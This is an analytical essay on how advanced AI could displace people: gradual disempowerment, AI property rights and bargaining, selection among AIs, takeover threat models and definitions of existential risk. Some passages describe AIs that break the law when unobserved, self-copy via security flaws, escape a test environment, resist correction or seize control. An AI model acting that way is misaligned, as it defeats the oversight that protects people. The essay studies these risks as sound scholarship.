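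A legal right not to be deleted might not be enough to prevent the conflict. Suppose people force the AI to work for them but treat it well enough that it receives 1,500 and they keep 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and people would rather use it than leave it alone and get 3,000. But no such bargain would work if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 to the winner, because giving the AI the 1,000 it could get by fighting would leave people with 2,999, less than they could get by leaving it alone.

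Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Courts could enforce smaller bargains, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. An attack would end all future trade of this kind. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, each side gains more from 1,667 bargains than it could have gained by attacking.

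Peace is not certain even with these figures. If one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Suppose that lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and that the other side will either attack at once or trade indefinitely. Trading is then the better choice only if the chance of an attack is below one-half. Contracts therefore have to make peace profitable and also convince each side that the other will keep it.

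The total of 5,000 also leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but for an impatient AI, even an endless series of trades might not be worth enough. If each trade is worth 3 and the AI values the next trade at $\delta$ times the present one, an endless series is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. This exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year from now at at least about 80 percent of the same gain today. With one trade a year, the figure would have to be above 99.94 percent.

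Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between them. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These examples suggest that trade can change how rivals treat each other, but they are weaker evidence about a rival that could replace its trading partners with machines.

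The proposal is mainly for "moderate-power" AI, which could cause a catastrophe but would risk a great deal by fighting. Salib and Goldstein accept that law may not restrain an AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably. They add that it might still restrain some superintelligences, because human work could remain valuable to them. As in Thompson's models, an AI would gain from trading with humans only if it couldn't get the same goods by itself with fewer resources.

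Property rights for AI could also make it harder for people to keep their economic niche. Korinek models people and machines as two populations, and one way people survive in the model is if machines never own more than they need for their upkeep. An AI with the right to keep its earnings could outbid people for farmland. Salib and Goldstein's contracts might prevent a war, but people could still lose their land through lawful sales.

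## How partial displacement could become complete

Lawful sales could lead from niche displacement to global replacement without anyone deciding that they should. A family that sells half its farm has lost part of its niche, and it may have to sell the other half later. Niche displacement could therefore last, or it could be only a stage before global replacement. In the competition equations, growth in AI's capacity was enough to cause this shift. Since 2025, much of the debate has concerned a different route, in which markets and governments gradually stop serving people because they no longer need them.

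### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and without trying because the systems cannot run without human work. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she has earned money by being useful to somebody else. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit writes that this usefulness is the main reason civilization serves human interests at all.

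States have needed taxpayers, skilled workers and soldiers, which has given rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. Harm from culture has also been limited, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

AI could remove these limits one at a time, even without seeking power. Companies would replace workers because their competitors did, and governments would automate their armies because their rivals did. Machines could go on spreading an ideology after it had ruined every person who believed in it. AI would also be better at pursuing the harmful goals that institutions already reward, such as selling addictive products.

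Kulveit and colleagues expect a failing institution to harm a healthy one at least as often as a healthy one corrects a failing one, because a company that has grown rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. People could move from the first to the second if machines outbid them for land and energy, or if suppliers stopped making human necessities because machine customers were more profitable.

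### From lost wages to lost farmland

Suppose the people of a country earn 60 units a year in wages and 40 from property. The government taxes all income at 30 percent and collects 30 units, 18 of them from wages. AI then raises total income to 300 units while wages fall to 15. Revenue triples to 90 units, but only 4.5 units of that come from wages.

The government's 60 extra units are more than enough to replace the 45 units of lost wages. But a general strike, which would once have cost the government at least 60 percent of its revenue, would now cost it about 5 percent, while the government could take away most people's income by stopping their payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", where the state repairs the damage to the economy but comes to depend less on people as they depend more on it.

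A company now wants a valley of farms for solar power. Solar panels would bring in far more tax than the farms do, so the government changes the law to let the company buy the land at its value as farmland. The farmers can still vote, but the parties need the company's money, and most voters live on payments that its taxes help to fund. The farmers do no essential work that they could threaten to stop, and the police are automated, so there are no officers who might side with them. Once these farmers are gone, fewer remain to object when the company wants the next valley.

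The links are all plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in "abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are wealthy. Those two countries, like Qatar, suggest that a government can pay its citizens well while giving them little say. Rentier states are therefore better evidence that losing tax revenue from citizens weakens their political claims than that it leaves them destitute. They are also an incomplete test, because they all still need human officials and soldiers.

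*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from capable AI to lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, for example by meeting people's economic needs. In the invented country, that protection depends on how reliably the government provides it.

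### When people have nothing left to trade

Critch and Krueger described a related path in 2020, in the same report as their argument about human fragility. In their account, people set up companies that run themselves, perhaps with the idealistic aim of making finance or supply chains more transparent. Some of these companies move into mining, drilling and forestry and sell raw materials to the others. Critch and Krueger think an economy in which machines do most of the trading would be bleak but would not yet threaten human survival. The threat arises when some group of companies can sustain itself and grow without people, who then have no leverage as trading partners.

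Nobody in particular would have built this machine economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe as a whole. Its pollution and resource use could kill people unless the companies agreed, for reasons other than what people produce, to provide something like welfare and environmental protection. To avoid this, Critch and Krueger want ways to coordinate that keep people and the AI systems on their side economically relevant.

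This account implies that people could lose their leverage suddenly even if automation were slow. The people who made the last vital component could bargain on behalf of everyone else until machines learned to make it. Partial displacement might therefore look stable until shortly before it became complete.

If an AI seized power while most people still had jobs, votes and farms, they could lose everything within days, without a stage of partial displacement first. AI could also gain control without seizing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects armies to hand over control because a force without AI would lose to one that had it, and companies to do so because human managers could not keep up. Such handovers could also make a takeover easier, because an AI that already ran the army, the banks and the power grid would have much less left to seize.

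### Competition among AIs

Competition could also change what AIs are like. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection acts on any population that meets three conditions: its members vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because developers adapt them to different uses, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever sells.

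Hendrycks imagines one company whose AI must never break the law and another whose AI only has to avoid getting caught. The two AIs may behave identically most of the time, but the second can also commit a crime when it would be profitable and nobody would notice. The second AI earns more, so other companies copy it. After months without a visible mistake, the companies also stop checking the AI's work to save money. If AIs then design their own successors, people lose influence over the next generation as well.

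Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI spread at people's expense, whatever the AI intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that an AI that automates people's jobs can be selfish in this sense without knowing what a human is.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that selection need not produce selfish creatures. Breeders of dogs and cattle chose which animals reproduced and often preferred docile ones. AI developers also choose which systems to copy. They can redesign a system instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, and they borrow improvements from one another. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision would be a grave danger.

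A 2026 exchange in the journal PNAS concerned how close AI is to going feral. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) warns that breeders of very complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic faults. It also cites experiments in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves without permission. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics, and that today's systems have no drives of their own. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. A reader challenged him with a recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An escape is not yet evolution, which would take many generations of copies, but it weakens the assurance that developers have their systems contained.

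The dispute over whether AIs would go feral may matter less to most people than it seems. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals. Cattle are docile, yet they have replaced wild grazing animals over much of the world because the people who bred them wanted the pasture. An obedient AI could displace workers and farmers in the same way if its owner profited. The dispute matters most for the owners, who would keep their place only as long as the AIs obeyed them.

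### Owners and voters

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who researches AI and concentrations of power, accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that they could still get income from ownership. If AIs earn no wages either, all income goes to the humans who own them. If AIs do earn wages, competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI wages. AIs could invest on people's behalf, so owners would not need to understand the new economy.

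Davidson expects this to concentrate wealth in very few hands. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its users want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A future with such concentrated power is hard to classify. A few thousand owners who controlled the machines would still have a niche, so this would not be global replacement. But everyone else might live on the owners' charity, much as the people in the settlement live on the AI's.

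Kulveit replied in the comments that shares and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so everything would depend on that one institution. Davidson answered that everything already does. A co-author of the paper pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, and it explains why losing wages matters even to people who own a lot.

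Voting raises a similar problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for making AI agents accountable through a kind of corporation, says that people will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Kulveit doubts that these formal powers would remain real. He notes that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend them. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that power can be lost without anyone noticing.

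Aligned AIs could warn people and act for them. Davidson asks why presidents and chief executives with truthful, superhuman advisers would let themselves lose control. Kulveit answers that an AI aligned with a government department would serve the department, whose interests may differ from those of the minister or the public. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that leaders might knowingly give up control in exchange for a century of wealth and power. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up.

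Such bargains could harm even people who refuse them. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The cautious group supervises its AIs closely and earns 5 percent a year, while the other lets its AIs act freely and earns 10 percent. After 50 years the cautious group has 11 times its original wealth, but its share of all wealth has fallen from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If the price of farmland has risen as fast as total wealth, the cautious group can buy less than a fifth as much land as before. People who already own enough land to feed themselves are safer, as long as nobody can force them to sell.

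### New roles and second thoughts

Past automation did not leave people without work, because they moved into jobs that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both. People may also stop preparing for a career once they expect AI to take it over, which would weaken human competition before AI could do the work.

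A healthy job market in the early years would not rule out complete displacement later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. Employment could hold up well while the competition still comes from those teams.

Governments could also change course. Davidson thinks a slow loss of power leaves time to understand the problem and fix it with help from AI, so he would postpone most of the work on it. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include every feedback that makes matters worse and none that holds them back. People react to what they think is coming, as depositors do when they hear a bank is about to fail. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to produce political movements and conflict, perhaps before the technology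 arrives, and these could slow, redirect or reverse its spread.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but Jedlička is right that they give much more attention to why it would fail. Davidson makes the related point that if economies, states and cultures reinforce one another, and all three serve people fairly well now, they might just as easily keep one another doing so. But conflict does not always help the weaker side. A frightened government might ban a dangerous system, or it might rush to automate its army before a rival does.

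Delay can also make displacement harder to reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI to the electricity grid, which a country can no longer switch off without unacceptable harm. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a similar dependence, with capability measured from 0 to 1. When AI's capability is 0.85, human capability declines to about 0.55 and stays there, but when AI's capability is 0.90, human capability collapses to about 0.10. For some levels of AI capability, the result depends on whether people already depend on AI at the start, so weakening the AI again might not restore lost skills. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) lists this kind of irreversibility as a common feature of tipping points.

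The exact threshold deserves little weight, because the paper calibrates the model partly on falling school mathematics scores, which have many possible causes. A more useful result is that crises help preserve human capability. With AI at 0.90 and crises set at 15 percent, human capability settles near 0.60 instead of 0.10, presumably because people have to practise doing without AI.

### Where displacement could stop

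Suppose that automation directly costs people a share $L$ of their income and influence, and that each loss weakens their resistance enough to cause another loss $k$ times as large. If $k$ is less than 1, the total is

$$L + kL + k^2L + \dots = \frac{L}{1-k}.$$

If $L$ is 20 percent and $k$ is 0.5, people lose 40 percent in total and displacement stops. If $k$ is 0.8, they lose everything, even though each loss is smaller than the one before. Nobody has measured $k$, and it would not stay constant. It could rise as people ran out of ways to resist, or fall if their losses led them to organize.

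Several measures could lower it. Davidson suggests that governments give everyone a share of the taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. People would then have an income that politicians did not have to renew each year, though a state would still have to protect the investments. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. In the invented country, too, a strike for such a law would have had far more force before wages collapsed than after.

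A single country might not be able to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if only some countries limit AI, the strongest economies will be those in which people have the least power. International agreement would reduce that pressure, as would anything that kept people useful, such as tasks that machines could not do or, in Lo and Zhao's model, repairs that AI could not make for itself. People farming land that machines have no use for are outside most of this process while that remains true, because they have no wages to lose and need little from the state.

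### Signs of a stopping point

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national output and of major corporate decisions, how much it spends without supervision, and how complex laws have become. These measures would show how much control people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. By its definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

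Signs that bear on this second question would be more useful:

| What to watch | Displacement may be stopping | Displacement may be spreading |
|---|---|---|
| New losses of work and income | They shrink while AI keeps improving | They grow or reach new institutions |
| Disputes over land, water and power | People win some against owners of machines | People lose, or the law changes first |
| Public payments and services | They hold up as taxes on wages fall | They shrink while total revenue grows |
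| Work handed to AI | Institutions sometimes take it back and cope | Nobody can take it back, or dares to try |
| Copying of AI systems | People decide which systems spread and can recall them | AIs choose their successors, or copies run without an owner |

Cuts to payments while revenue was growing would be an especially bad sign, because the government could not blame a lack of money. The last row is harder to observe. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators assess whether an AI agent and the systems around it have everything they need to evolve, and set measurable limits.

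A pause in displacement means little if AI has also stopped improving, since displacement could resume with the next generation of machines. Taking work back is a better test because people can try it deliberately. A city could run its water supply without AI for a week and see what failed. Even good results would not rule out a sudden takeover, and they could change quickly if machines learned to make the last vital component that people still made.

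## What the distinction changes in estimates of existential risk

If displacement stopped and several billion people went on farming land that the machines had no use for, writers on existential risk would disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened, because some count only deaths in their estimates of the danger from AI and others also count a permanent loss of control.

### Sorting the outcomes

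The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) adopts his definition and adds that it covers futures in which people survive but can never escape a far worse state. Bostrom's definition is similar but refers to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. Under that wording, the end of humanity might not be an existential catastrophe if AI successors went on to build something of great value.

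| Outcome | Do people die out? | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| People lose some niches but govern themselves on what remains | No | Probably not, unless they have lost most of what humanity could have become |
| People survive without control of their future | No | Usually yes, if the loss is permanent |
| People die out | Yes | Yes, unless worthy successors count |

The middle row includes both the farmers the machines ignore and the settlement that lives on deliveries. The farmers run their own villages, but they have no say in what happens to the rest of the world or, ultimately, to their own land. People could therefore keep a niche and still suffer an existential catastrophe.

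Even the first row is uncertain, because if self-governing people kept a tenth of the Earth while machines took everything else within reach, including other galaxies, humanity would have lost nearly all the space it could have expanded into.

### What life without control is worth

People disagree about the middle row partly because they value different things. Most of the people who might ever live would have lived in the distant future, on worlds that the machines now own, so a few billion survivors on Earth hardly change the total for someone who cares equally about all of them. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their children, the settlement is far better than death. Anyone who shares Sparrow's view that domination is itself a disaster might place it somewhere in between.

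Growiec and Prettner's economic model shows how much can depend on such values. They imagine a planner who decides for humanity whether to develop AI that could automate all work but might kill everyone. The planner will pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and often prefers not to build the AI. That changes only if extra consumption keeps adding to well-being without limit, because a rich enough future can then outweigh the risk. The same assumption would make the settlement look much worse, since people kept in modest comfort would miss almost all the possible gains.

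### One danger, two risk figures

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI takes permanent control. If humans die out in half of those cases, the risk of extinction is 10 percent. If they die out in only a tenth of them, it is 2 percent. But if permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, the risk of existential catastrophe is 20 percent either way.

Some people would give the middle case partial weight. Let extinction be worth 0 and a future under human control be worth 1, and let survival without control be worth $v$. If $q$ is the chance that people die out after losing control, the expected loss is

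$$0.2\,\bigl[1 - (1-q)\,v\bigr].$$

| Value of survival without control ($v$) | Expected loss if $q$ is 50% | Expected loss if $q$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than extinction) | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 3.8% |
| −0.5 (worse than extinction) | 25% | 29% |

The last row would apply if the AI mistreated the people it kept. A lower chance of extinction would then make the outlook worse.

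The 20 percent also depends on what counts as losing control. Growiec and Prettner divide the chance of doom into four steps. AI that beats people at all economically valuable work arrives with probability $p_1$, and then takes over the important decisions with probability $p_2$. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability $p_3$. If they do not, the AI may still resist correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong, with probability $p_4$. A takeover ends well only if the AI starts with the right goals and also accepts correction, so

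$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2\,\bigl[1 - (1-p_3)(1-p_4)\bigr].$$

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the chance that AI takes over is 40 percent and the chance of doom is about 21 percent. The 19-point difference is the chance that a benevolent AI governs people who can no longer interfere. Growiec and Prettner count such futures as the best available. Anyone who objects to every permanent loss of control would count them as doom too, and put the chance of doom at 40 percent.

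### What surveys ask

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In one question, it asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 responses was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 95 percent or more of respondents received each type of question that mentioned extinction, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the answers did not come only from a worried minority.

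The question combines extinction and disempowerment, so a researcher who was certain that AI would take control and kill nobody could give the same answer as one who was certain that everyone would die. Later accounts often mention only extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, gives the mean answer to a version limited to the next 100 years as a "14.4% extinction risk", although that version also asked about disempowerment.

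Newer surveys have kept the combined wording. The audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version, and the median answer before the event was in the 40–60 percent range. People who attend an event on existential risk are unlikely to be typical, and the organizers had added the condition that AI development continued unimpeded. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the 2023 question word for word. The result is weak evidence about the risk because the models have learned from the same human debate.

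### Forecasts that count deaths

Questions in forecasting tournaments are usually about deaths. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 88 superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier questions) and about 30 AI experts estimated the risk that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and the risk that it would cause extinction. The organizers defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

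The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and of extinction at 3 percent. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. Both groups therefore thought AI was several times more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than nearly all of it.

The tournament's organizers have since asked another panel of experts a similar question about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the answers depend heavily on how much AI improves by 2030. The median expert gives a 2 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks by then.

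A question about deaths within a five-year period would miss much of both niche displacement and global replacement. If people moved into the settlement peacefully and their numbers shrank over a century because they had few children, no five-year period would contain enough deaths to count. When the same panel was asked about political power, the median expert gave roughly a 25 percent chance that rapid progress would help turn two more of the largest economies authoritarian by 2040. But in that case people would lose power to other people, who might still control the machines.

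Counting deaths is practical for forecasters because a census can show whether a tenth of humanity has died, whereas it would be hard to prove that humanity had permanently lost its potential.

### How many people would die in a takeover

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research treat control and survival separately. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than deals they mostly honour. He guesses that if this happened, about half of the people alive would die on average, and there would be a 25 percent chance of everyone dying within 300 years as a result. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition against their will.

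He estimates that an AI takeover would carry a 25 percent risk of human extinction. About 15 percentage points of that come from industrial growth that leaves people no way to live, roughly 5 from killing during the takeover, and 4 from AIs that actively want people dead. In the 75 percent of takeovers without extinction, he estimates that about a third of people still die. If the chance of takeover is 20 percent, his figures imply a 5 percent overall risk of extinction.

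Much depends on Greenblatt's guess that an AI would be about 85 percent likely to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or because others would reward it. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Greenblatt expects everyone to die if the AI has no such motive, so with the reader's figure, a takeover would probably lead to extinction.

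Greenblatt's 25 percent is the chance of human extinction if global replacement occurs. He treats global replacement as the almost inevitable result of a takeover, so nearly all the survivors in his estimate would live at the AI's discretion.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

RAND, an American research organization, published a study in 2025 on whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarizes it in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one.

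They judged that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people would be too widely scattered for the blasts, fallout and darkened skies to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the population to recover. A combination of diseases might come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

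Isolated survivors could not escape extreme climate change in the same way. Ordinary warming would drive people towards the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of the most potent greenhouse gases could leave "no environmental niche" for humanity. An AI would have to produce these gases without anyone stopping it. Vermeer's team concluded that it would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing human extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, people to help it and hide its work, and the ability to keep operating after those people were gone.

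The study is good evidence that killing everyone deliberately would be hard, but it provides much less evidence about accidental extinction. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. However, those scenarios did not include a machine economy whose waste heat made the planet too hot for humans, which could cause extinction even if that was not a goal.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI could take control without killing many people and then cause extinction at any later time. Its example is the Netherlands in 1940, where about nine million people surrendered after a German bombing raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150. A commenter correctly noted that RAND had deliberately limited its question to extinction, and said the reply was therefore changing the subject. Still, a low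 chance of immediate extinction does not make a takeover safe. The Dutch example is weaker evidence that control would last, since other armies drove the Germans out within five years.

RAND experts disagree about what counts as an existential risk. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, two of them doubt that AI poses an irreversible threat, partly because humans have proved resilient. Two others think it threatens humanity's future and argue that harm can be existential without people dying.

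### Which camps expect which outcome

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three camps. Some of the team work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The paper's "replacement doctrine" is easy to misread here, because it predicts that AI will replace people at work while human civilization continues.

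| Doctrine | Who controls the AI? | Expected outcome for people |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Whoever builds superintelligence first | One state or group dominates everyone else |
| Extinction | Nobody | People die out or permanently lose control |
| Replacement | People, through existing institutions | They lose some or most work but remain owners and consumers |

The replacement doctrine is closest to niche displacement. Its most radical supporters expect machines to do nearly all the work, so they have to assume that human property survives. The dominance doctrine leaves open what happens to most people, because the winners might share their wealth or treat everyone else much as an uncaring AI would.

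The extinction doctrine includes futures in which people live on under permanent subjugation. Amadori and colleagues keep the name because extinction is the outcome its supporters predict most often, and because they consider the other outcomes about as grave and irreversible. The second reason is a value judgement, and someone who would much rather live under subjugation than die need not accept it.

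Lists of personal estimates, often called p(doom), mix these outcomes even more freely. Amadori and colleagues list Christiano at 50 percent, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46. In 2023 he gave separate estimates for different outcomes. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, the chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future by then, by whatever means, at 46 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a warning that people who offer such numbers are giving "their gut feeling".

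News reports can also blur the outcomes. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported an estimate explicitly about deaths. That week, Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Losing control could lead to extinction, but Christiano did not say in the quoted passage that it would.

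The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a different distinction, between decisive and accumulative existential risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligence seizing power. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Either kind could kill everyone or leave survivors. A forecast that counts deaths over five years could capture a decisive catastrophe but might cover only the last stage of an accumulative one.

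### Doubts about the whole chain

All these estimates depend on the assumption that AI could escape human control, which some researchers reject. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool, comparable to electricity, that people can and should keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If that is right, the 20 percent in the example is far too high, and the risks of disempowerment and extinction are both lower as a result.

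*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would bring disaster. A system might pursue limited goals, such as running a company well, without trying to control everything that could affect its profits. Its values might also be close enough to ours to avoid disaster. Writers have warned that leaving a single value, such as variety, out of an AI's goals could ruin the future. Grace compares this to leaving the nose out of a drawing of a face, which image-generating AI rarely does because it learns from examples.

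Her second point bears on the middle case. An AI with slightly wrong values might give people a good life under its rule or leave them room to govern themselves. But an AI that learns what people value may not act on it, as Grace acknowledges when she considers systems that only pretend to share our goals.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that talk of extinction distracts from the growing power of a few technology companies. He notes that by November 2025, nobody had observed AI improving itself in a sustained way without human direction. This part of his case had weakened by July 2026, when 1,171 employees of AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading firms believed they could be close to automating AI research. His concern about concentrated power is harder to dismiss, because most people could lose their influence even if the machines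 always obeyed their owners.

New evidence could settle some of these disputes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to analyse the arguments of guests on one popular podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over what would happen and what would cause it, and less over values. But about two-fifths of the definitions and value judgements across all the arguments analysed were unstated. Two guests could therefore agree that doom would be terrible without noticing that only one of them counted human survival without control as doom.

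### Choosing safeguards

Measures that stop AI from taking control also prevent the deaths that might follow. Other measures help people survive a takeover but do little to prevent one.

| Safeguard | Effect on the risk of losing control | Effect on the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI until people can oversee it | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Making AI's goals match human ones | Lowers it | Lowers it |
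| Keeping people's work, votes and property effective | Lowers the risk of a gradual loss | Lowers it indirectly |
| Pandemic surveillance, fewer warheads and limits on potent greenhouse gases | Removes some threats an AI could use | Lowers it, mostly during a takeover |
| Giving AI a slight wish to keep people alive | Almost none | Could lower it greatly |

Some people who build AI support slowing it down. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Vermeer opposes a shutdown because people would lose AI's benefits, but he supports safety research and the measures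 in the fourth row, which would also reduce dangers unrelated to AI.

If the chance of a takeover is 20 percent and the chance that people then die out is 50 percent, the risk of extinction is 10 percent. A measure that halves the chance of a takeover cuts the risk of extinction to 5 percent and the risk of losing control from 20 percent to 10 percent. A second measure, which cuts the chance of dying out after a takeover to 10 percent, lowers the risk of extinction further, to 2 percent, but leaves the risk of losing control at 20 percent. On the scale used earlier, the second measure is better only if survival without control is worth more than about 0.77 of a future under human control.

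If a takeover would carry only a 10 percent chance of human extinction, measures that prevent deaths afterwards can achieve less. Eliminating that chance would be better than halving the risk of a takeover only if survival without control were worth more than about 0.91 times as much as survival with it. The more likely people are to survive a takeover, the stronger the case for spending on preventing one, unless life without control would be nearly as good as life with it.

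Greenblatt thinks that, on typical views, people should act much the same whether extinction after a takeover is 10 or 90 percent likely. This is reasonable for anyone who cares mostly about the long-term future, because humanity would lose most of it after a takeover in either case. It is less convincing for someone who cares only whether people alive today survive.

About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. Suppose that a five-year pause would remove a 20 percent risk of an AI takeover, but that AI would otherwise immediately end all other deaths. Nearly 4 percent of people would then die because of the pause. If everyone would die soon after half of all takeovers, the pause would save 10 percent of people on average, so someone who counted only these lives would support it. If everyone would die after only a tenth of takeovers, it would save 2 percent, and the same person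 would oppose it. But the pause would then also remove an 18 percent chance that people would survive a takeover and live without control, which could be reason enough to support it.
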